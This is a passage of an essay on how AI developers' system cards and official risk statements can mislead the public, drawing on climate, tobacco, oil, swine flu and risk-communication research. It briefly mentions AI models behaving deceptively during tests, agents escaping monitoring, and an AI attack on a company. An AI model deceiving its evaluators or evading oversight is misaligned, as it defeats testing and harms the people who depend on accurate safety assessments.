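In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. This range left out future rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, because scientists could not yet model them well. The IPCC stated the exclusion openly, but a reader who saw only the range could take 59 centimeters for the upper limit, even though that figure included nothing for the least understood part of the danger. The 2013 assessment, which included an estimate of these changes, gave 26 to 82 centimeters. An AI developer that reports only the risks it can measure would mislead readers in a similar way.

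Governments exert political influence on IPCC reports when they approve the summary. Scientists write a full report, often more than a thousand pages long, which governments accept as a whole. The scientists also draft a short Summary for Policymakers and revise it after governments comment. Delegates then meet, usually for about a week, and approve the summary line by line with the scientists present. Each sentence needs consensus, so a few determined governments can delay one. The scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the full report, so governments find it easier to delete a finding or make it vaguer than to insert a false one.

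In 2014, for example, delegates removed graphs of emissions by countries' income level from one summary. The underlying material stayed in the public full report, so readers could compare the two. Readers of a system card can't make that comparison, because the fuller document is inside the company.

Government review usually makes the summaries longer. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts with final versions and found that the text grew by 17 to 53 percent across recent rounds. Sections shrank mainly where the subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree. Length is a crude measure, since a longer text can still be vaguer, but the result is evidence against the idea that governments routinely remove the science.

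Other evidence counts against a general tendency to understate. In 2007 the IPCC reported that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued. The claim had no sound basis, and the panel withdrew it in 2010. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what later happened, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. They found no systematic tendency to predict too much or too little warming. Brysse and colleagues also acknowledge that assessments have sometimes predicted too much. These studies suggest that understatement is most likely for effects that scientists cannot model well, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. This is a concern for AI risk assessments, since nobody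 can model a loss of control well either.

### Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies

Bommasani and colleagues use two industries to show what can happen when companies know more about a danger than the public does. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the early 1950s. In 1954 American cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the link, while research they privately funded supported it. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo. The companies could create doubt without proving that cigarettes were safe. They supported research organizations that called for more studies, which made a largely settled question look open.

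The US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. From 1966, cigarette packs had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this single line and against stronger warnings, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The weaker federal rule overrode stricter state efforts. The word "may" was accurate, as was the statement by Heron's developer that it "cannot rule out" some assistance to an attacker, but the warning understated what the government already knew.

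Lawsuits eventually forced the tobacco companies to release their internal documents. The four largest companies did not settle with 52 state and territorial attorneys general until 1998, more than four decades after the campaign began. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over the first 25 years at between $200 billion and $240 billion.

Oil companies also received early warnings. In 1968 researchers told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, that carbon dioxide in the air could realistically rise by 25 percent by 2000, and that melting ice caps and rising seas might follow. In 1980 an engineer, John Laurmann, told an institute task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that promoted the expansion of fossil fuels and played down the risk. Exxon's own scientists were also making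 projections of warming. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found that later observations bore out 63 to 83 percent of these projections, a figure that Bommasani and colleagues describe as their accuracy.

Bommasani and colleagues call the companies' internal evidence "conclusive", but elsewhere describe the predicted consequences as "speculative". "Speculative" seems fairer for 1980, when nobody could know how accurate the projections would be. The evidence better supports the criticism that the companies told the public climate projections were too uncertain to rely on while their own experts were making specific projections.

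Even a gap between a company's internal and public accounts may not amount to fraud. Exxon's scientists published some of their climate research in journals, and in 2019 a New York judge ruled that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil misled investors about how it accounted for future climate costs. The case was narrowly about the company's planning, so the ruling did not clear its public statements in general. But it shows how much a prosecutor may have to prove after finding such a gap.

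### Whether people panic

British ministers and Italian officials both wanted to prevent public alarm. Officials often justify soft wording by saying that people would otherwise panic. Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters since the 1950s, generally defining it as fleeing without thinking and without regard for others, and have seldom found it.

Norris Johnson studied witness statements from the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. He found little of the ruthless competition reporters had described, and many guests tried to help one another. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher (2009) collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 bombings on London's transport system. Many more survivors described people helping strangers than pushing them aside, although those who behaved badly may have been less willing to say so.

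Reacting too slowly is often more dangerous than panicking. Many people in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 stopped to make phone calls or collect their belongings before heading for the stairs. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess (2008) use the term "elite panic" for cases where officials fear public panic so much that they withhold information or overreact themselves.

However, people who don't panic may still do more than officials advise. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left the surrounding area. They left in an orderly way, and their caution is understandable after days of contradictory statements from the company and the authorities.

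The research also covers mainly people who face an immediate physical danger and can do something about it. Most people could not flee from an AI catastrophe, and few studies examine how the public would react to a warning that one might happen within a few years. Financial markets may also behave differently. In a bank run, each depositor has a good reason to withdraw money because others are doing so, even if the bank was initially sound.

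Officials who speak of panic may really mean lost sales. British shoppers who stopped buying beef in March 1996 hurt farmers, but they were not panicking. For a family that could eat chicken instead, avoiding beef was an easy precaution. An agency that fears a "panic" over an AI model may similarly be worried about the developer's share price. A fall in that price is a real cost, but disaster research neither confirms nor refutes the worry, and an official who has it in mind should say so.

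### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Officials can also do harm by warning too strongly. In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories identified a swine flu virus that resembled the presumed cause of the 1918 pandemic, and further tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. In March David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, wrote of a "strong possibility" that the virus would spread widely in the next flu season. He recommended vaccinating nearly everyone in the United States, and President Gerald Ford announced the campaign on 24 March.

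Vaccination began in October, but the expected pandemic never came. Officials suspended the campaign in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyze and sometimes kill, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg investigated the decision at the government's request and reported in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that the experts had privately thought a pandemic unlikely. The experts' estimates ranged from about 2 to 20 percent, but nobody had asked them for numbers before the decision. The president heard "strong possibility" and did not learn how low the estimates were, much as the British public heard that the risk from BSE was "remote" and did not learn how uncertain it was.

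The warning was less foolish than it looks in hindsight. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed about 70,000 Americans by a common estimate. A 2 percent chance of another like it means

0.02 × 70,000 = 1,400

expected deaths, many times the number the vaccine is thought to have caused. Preparing made sense even at the bottom of the experts' range. But Neustadt and Fineberg argued that officials had decided more than they needed to in March. They could have ordered the vaccine and stored it, and agreed in advance what evidence would lead them to use it. Instead they committed themselves to vaccinating everyone, and then had no planned point at which to reconsider when new cases failed to appear.

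Any official who remembers that Sencer lost his job early in 1977 will see a risk in raising an alarm, but after De Bernardinis's conviction, reassuring the public looks risky too. Officials in both countries would have served the public better by giving a probability, or at least a range, and explaining what would change it.

### What carries over to AI

Bommasani and colleagues apply two of these cases, tobacco and fossil fuels, to AI. They see the same imbalance of information between companies and the public, and a similar need for independent checks, because a company with a product to sell can distort how people understand the risks even when much of the evidence is public. They also warn that a weak early rule can last, as the 1966 cigarette label did. They think independent assessment would help honest companies too, by making it easier to show in court that a developer had behaved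 responsibly.

Comparing AI companies with tobacco or oil companies doesn't imply that they have the same motives. Many AI developers have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, though Bommasani and colleagues write that only time will tell whether the companies live up to them. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product killed people, while the head of Anthropic has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization. A developer that softens a system card today may have more in common with the British officials, who were mostly sincere and worried about overreaction, than with an industry that deliberately created doubt.

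Other differences make AI harder to govern. A country can regulate the cigarettes sold in its shops despite some smuggling, but AI systems cross borders easily. Smokers who learn the truth can quit, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. AI models may also behave deceptively during tests, so a developer can be wrong about its own product in a way that a cigarette maker could not.

Company silence may also matter more for AI than it did for tobacco and oil. In the 1950s the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill asked British doctors about their smoking habits and then tracked who died, without needing anything from a tobacco company. Climate scientists at universities reached much the same conclusions as Exxon's own scientists. The companies could delay public acceptance of the evidence but could not stop outsiders from finding it. Outside researchers have no comparable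 way to study an AI model that exists only on its developer's computers.

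## How wording and silence affect what the public understands

Outsiders who can't examine a model have to rely on what its developer and government testers write about it. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people read official statements about risk, but most concern climate change, vaccines or economic statistics. They show how readers handle uncertain wording in general, but it is less clear how far the results apply to AI.

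### What readers take "very likely" to mean

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means more than 90 percent, "likely" more than 66, "unlikely" less than 33 and "very unlikely" less than 10. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand them that way in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, volunteers gave the probability they thought the writers had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the writers might have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time.

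Very few people gave a range that fitted the definition. For "very likely", 3 percent of those without the table and 6 percent of those with it did so. This test is strict, since somebody who took "very likely" to mean 85 to 95 percent would fail it. For "very unlikely", about half of each group gave a range entirely outside the definition. The researchers had rewritten four sentences so that each word appeared equally often, and some became double negatives that may have confused people.

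A much larger follow-up study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, found the same pattern. In every sample, people read the panel's probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the panel intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) puts the average reading at 62 percent for "very likely" and 41 percent for "very unlikely". That is a gap of 21 percentage points, where the panel intends more than 80.

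Half of the people in the large study saw the numerical range next to each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", while the other half had the table of definitions. The first group's readings matched the definitions more often and varied less, both between people and between languages. Since both groups had access to the numbers, the improvement came from putting them in the sentence.

Another approach is to change the definitions to match how people already use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based new ranges on American participants' answers. According to Budescu, these ranges matched about 40 percent of British and Australian participants' interpretations, compared with 26 percent for the panel's own ranges.

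Such scales also group very small probabilities together, which is a bigger problem for AI than for most climate findings. The panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 percent, including both a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance. Printing "less than 1 percent" beside the term would not distinguish them, so a developer would have to give its actual estimate.

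### One AI risk in three wordings

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, privately estimates a 5 percent chance that an amateur will use Heron to make a dangerous pathogen in the next year. The table lists three ways to publish that estimate.

| Version | Sentence in the system card | What the studies predict |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | "It is very unlikely that an amateur will use Heron to make a dangerous pathogen in the next year." | An average reading of about 41 percent, with wide disagreement between readers |
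| Word with a range | The same sentence, with "very unlikely (less than 10 percent)" | Readings closer to the range and to each other, though many readers still miss it |
| Number | "We estimate a 5 percent chance that an amateur will use Heron to make a dangerous pathogen in the next year." | Readers know the company's estimate, but some may think it more precise than it is |

The prediction for the number is the least certain, because the climate experiments compared words alone with words plus ranges and did not test a number alone. The prediction rests on Budescu's observation that people avoid exact figures because such figures can suggest false precision.

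Based on these results, the word alone makes the risk sound about eight times larger than the developer thinks it is. Vague words make small probabilities sound larger and large ones sound smaller, so they don't always help a company that wants to reassure people. They would also weaken the most serious warnings the most. If the safety team thought the chance was 95 percent and wrote "very likely", readers would take it to mean about 62 percent.

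Some people may answer "50 percent" when they mean that they don't know, which would pull the 41 percent average toward the middle. The volunteers in Illinois also reported what they thought the writers meant, which may not be what they believed themselves. People tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is very bad, so readings for an AI catastrophe might be higher.

The statement "we cannot rule out that Heron offers some assistance" in Heron's card is not on the panel's scale and has no agreed meaning. The closest test of this wording concerns vaccines. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a statement that vaccines have no link to autism with one emphasizing that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly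 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated.

In the vaccine experiment, "cannot rule out" alarmed people when it replaced a flat "no". Heron's card uses the phrase in place of "probably", which should make the danger sound smaller. The experiment did not test that substitution, but it suggests that the phrase can mislead in either direction, depending on what the writer knows and leaves unsaid.

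### How people read silence

In the economic theory of disclosure, companies reveal bad news because outsiders assume the worst about a company that says nothing. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers but often stayed silent about low ones. The guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high.

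In the earlier example, developers' risks ran evenly from 0 to 100. If outsiders always assume that a silent developer has the average risk of 50, every developer with a risk above 50 is better off staying silent. Half of all developers would then publish nothing, even if publishing were free and they had all tested.

The guessers became more suspicious when the researchers told them the right answer after each round. But people who read system cards rarely learn afterwards which results the company left out.

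Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012). Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. These films earned 10 to 30 percent more at the American box office than otherwise similar films shown to critics in advance. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that many ticket buyers did not treat the missing reviews as a warning.

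Filmgoers know that reviews normally exist, and players in the game knew there was a secret number. But readers of a system card can't be suspicious about a test or event they have never heard of, so the experiments may understate how much an omission can mislead them.

### Whether candor costs trust

Officials and scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, examined this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure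 "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The table combines the results of the four online experiments. It shows how much trust changed compared with readers who saw only the figure. The changes are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers normally vary.

| How the text stated the uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range of numbers | −0.15 | −0.03 |
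| As a sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A difference of 0.55 means that if we picked one reader of each text at random, the reader who saw only the figure would trust the number more about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. The range barely lowered trust in the number, and its effect on trust in the source was too small to distinguish from zero.

The sentence in words probably did worse because readers learned from it that the number might be wrong, but not by how much. In a third experiment with about 1,200 people, the researchers compared more formats, using a fall in unemployment of 116,000 that might have been anywhere from 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number fell significantly when they printed this wide range alone, but not when they printed it after the central figure. The word "estimated" did not affect trust, but readers who saw it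 did not notice any uncertainty.

These results support giving both an estimate and a range on Heron's card, such as "5 percent (between 1 and 12 percent)". "An estimated 5 percent" alone would probably sound exact, and "between 1 and 12 percent" alone might make readers trust the developer somewhat less.

Van der Bles and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a numerical range on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw 3.9 percent with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent considered the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers. In an experiment on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the range the same way as everyone else.

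These texts all concerned facts about the present or past, while an AI risk estimate is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to COVID-19 with an international sample of 10,519 people and several smaller studies. Ranges again had little effect on trust, including for figures about the future. However, forecasts of COVID-19 cases rest on data from earlier weeks, while estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no earlier AI catastrophes to draw on.

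*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) examined the effects of admitting a product's drawbacks, which is different from admitting that a number is uncertain. Its experiments compared open and vague descriptions of vaccines among more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered their trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

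The trade-off looks different for AI. Health officials want people to accept a vaccine because it protects them, so lower acceptance can lead to deaths, whereas a developer wants people to accept its model mainly because it earns money from it. If a frank system card persuades a hospital to wait for better safeguards, the disclosure may have served its purpose. But the developer loses the sale, and the trust its frankness builds may go partly to the industry as a whole.

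Some evidence seems to point the other way. People who read the CDC's new text on autism trusted the agency less, although it admitted more uncertainty than the old text. But the research on vaccines and autism is fairly clear-cut, so the new text exaggerated the doubt, and some readers may have trusted the agency less because they recognized this. The University of Copenhagen quotes Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of the researchers, as warning that highlighting uncertainty in such a case can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence".

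In a British trial from April 2021, summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers rewrote messages designed to persuade people to get a COVID-19 vaccine so that they set out the benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers found the balanced messages no less trustworthy, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy than the originals. This is relevant to AI companies because they most need to convince readers who already doubt them.

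### When a reassurance proves false

Van der Bles and Petersen measured trust before their readers could learn whether a statement was right. Their results imply that an official loses little trust by being open at the start. They don't show what happens to trust in an official who reassures people and turns out to be wrong.

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this with 328 British adults in November 2020. Each participant imagined a government representative announcing a new COVID-19 vaccine. In one version, he confirmed that it was 60 percent effective and would allow the country to lift restrictions. In the other, he gave a range of 50 to 70 percent, explained why he couldn't be more precise, and said the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then read that the best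 research put the figure nearer to 40 percent.

After the announcement, the group that heard the confident version and the group that heard the cautious one trusted the representative equally. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further in the confident group, which ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the cautious group. With a gap of that size, a random person from the cautious group would trust him more than a random person from the confident group about 60 percent of the time. Willingness to be vaccinated also fell further in the confident group.

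The cautious representative was also wrong, because the true figure of 40 percent was outside the range he had given. Admitting uncertainty still partly protected him. The announcements differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show whether the range, the explanation or the word "hopefully" made the difference. The participants were mostly women, fairly young, and already distrustful of the government's handling of the pandemic, and they were reacting to an imaginary event.

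The direction of the result fits Lord Phillips's conclusion, based on testimony about mad cow disease, that people felt betrayed when official reassurances proved wrong. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* also quotes van der Bles as saying that reporting uncertain estimates as absolutes may cause bad feeling "if people end up feeling misled".

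*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who had doubts about COVID-19 vaccines. Of these, 265, almost 35 percent, reported that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. About 61 percent of the 265 felt that important information was missing, and about 91 percent blamed communication they could not understand. These are people's own explanations for their attitudes, and the survey left out everyone who was happy to be vaccinated. Still, the results are a useful warning to developers that a system card that discloses everything in a hundred pages of technical language could annoy readers almost as much as one that leaves things out.

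The experiment by Batteux and colleagues suggests that an AI developer would lose more trust after an incident if it had confidently said "our tests are secure" than if it had said "we have found no escapes, but our monitoring covers only part of what our agents do". The participants learned the truth within minutes, while readers of a softened system card may never learn it. A company that expects no incident, or doesn't expect anybody to find out, has less reason to worry about losing trust this way.

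### What warnings about AI do

Some critics argue that talk about extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, developers and agencies would have a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short text, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none.

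The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, all the groups thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

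The study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It measured opinions immediately after reading, so it can't show what years of coverage would do. It also doesn't test whether talk of extinction takes up legislators' time, which is more limited than people's capacity to worry about both kinds of risk. Since the control group read nothing, some of the effect could come from reading any worrying news about AI.

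A message can also raise people's estimate of a danger without making them act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They tested actual messages and report that concern rises more when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. This gives them a reason to measure carefully which messages work, but also a reason to judge a message by how much it moves people rather than how well it informs them.

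The two findings are compatible. If both are right, an accurate statement about catastrophic risk would make people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and leave them as worried as before about other harms, and few would act on it. Neither finding gives much support to the fear of mass alarm that officials sometimes give as a reason for silence.

### What polls show

The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reported that 50 percent of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Pew had asked the same question in earlier years. The share who were more concerned rose sharply around the release of ChatGPT, from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and then stayed roughly level.

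In an August 2024 Pew survey, 59 percent of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Neither question was about honesty. Someone could believe that a company reports its risks truthfully but behaves recklessly, or that an agency would publish accurate findings but do nothing about them.

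Pew conducted these surveys before the incidents of 2026. Hindustan Times cited the poll on stricter guardrails when President Trump renamed AI. That poll was about policy, so comparing it with Pew's results can't show whether the attack on Hugging Face made anyone more worried. To find out, a pollster would have to repeat the earlier question with the same wording. With about 5,000 people in each survey, a 3-point change would be detectable, but it might have another cause, such as news about jobs.

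Surveys can overstate how many people know about the incidents, because some respondents claim to recognize events that never happened. A careful survey would include a made-up incident and subtract the share of respondents who claim to recognize it from the share who recognize each real one. It would also ask respondents what happened, because someone who has heard that "AI hacked a company" may not know that the AI belonged to OpenAI, or that the company had missed earlier warnings.

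### An experiment on withheld AI risk information

None of the experiments above compared an official statement about AI risk with a softened or incomplete version, or varied whether a company, a government or a scientist made the statement. A researcher could combine existing methods to do this, using a fictional case like Heron's. Each participant would read one of five versions of a page from the system card.

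| Version | What readers see about the pathogen risk |
|---|---|
| Full | "Heron would probably be of real help to an amateur attacker." |
| Full, with results | The same sentence, plus the trial: 14 of 20 steps with Heron, 6 with a search engine |
| Softened | "We cannot rule out that Heron offers some assistance." |
| Redacted | A note that the writers removed their conclusion for security reasons |
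| Omitted | Nothing |

A third of each version's readers would be told that the developer wrote the page, a third that a government institute did, and a third that university scientists did. That makes 15 groups. Everyone would then estimate how likely the testers thought Heron was to help an attacker. They would also report how worried they were, how much they trusted the writers, and whether they thought a regulator should delay the release.

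Two weeks later, the researcher would show everybody the safety team's internal conclusion, half in a correction by the writers and half in a newspaper investigation, and then measure trust again. People who had read one of the full versions would learn nothing new about the danger, so any change in their trust would show how much it drifts without a revelation. If trust fell further in the other groups, the difference would show how much was lost by withholding or softening the conclusion. Comparing the correction with the investigation would show whether the writers lose less trust by disclosing the conclusion before a newspaper does.

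To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

people, or 5,880 in all 15 groups. If a quarter of the participants did not return for the second part, the researcher would have to recruit 7,840. That is fewer people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

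Paid participants read the page they are given, but most people will learn about a system card from a headline, if they hear of it at all. The researcher could therefore give each version to journalists, ask them to write a short news story from it, and test the stories on a second sample. Softened wording would do less harm in the news than in the card itself if the journalists called outside experts and restored the missing doubts. If they copied the company's sentence instead, it would reach far more people than the card could.
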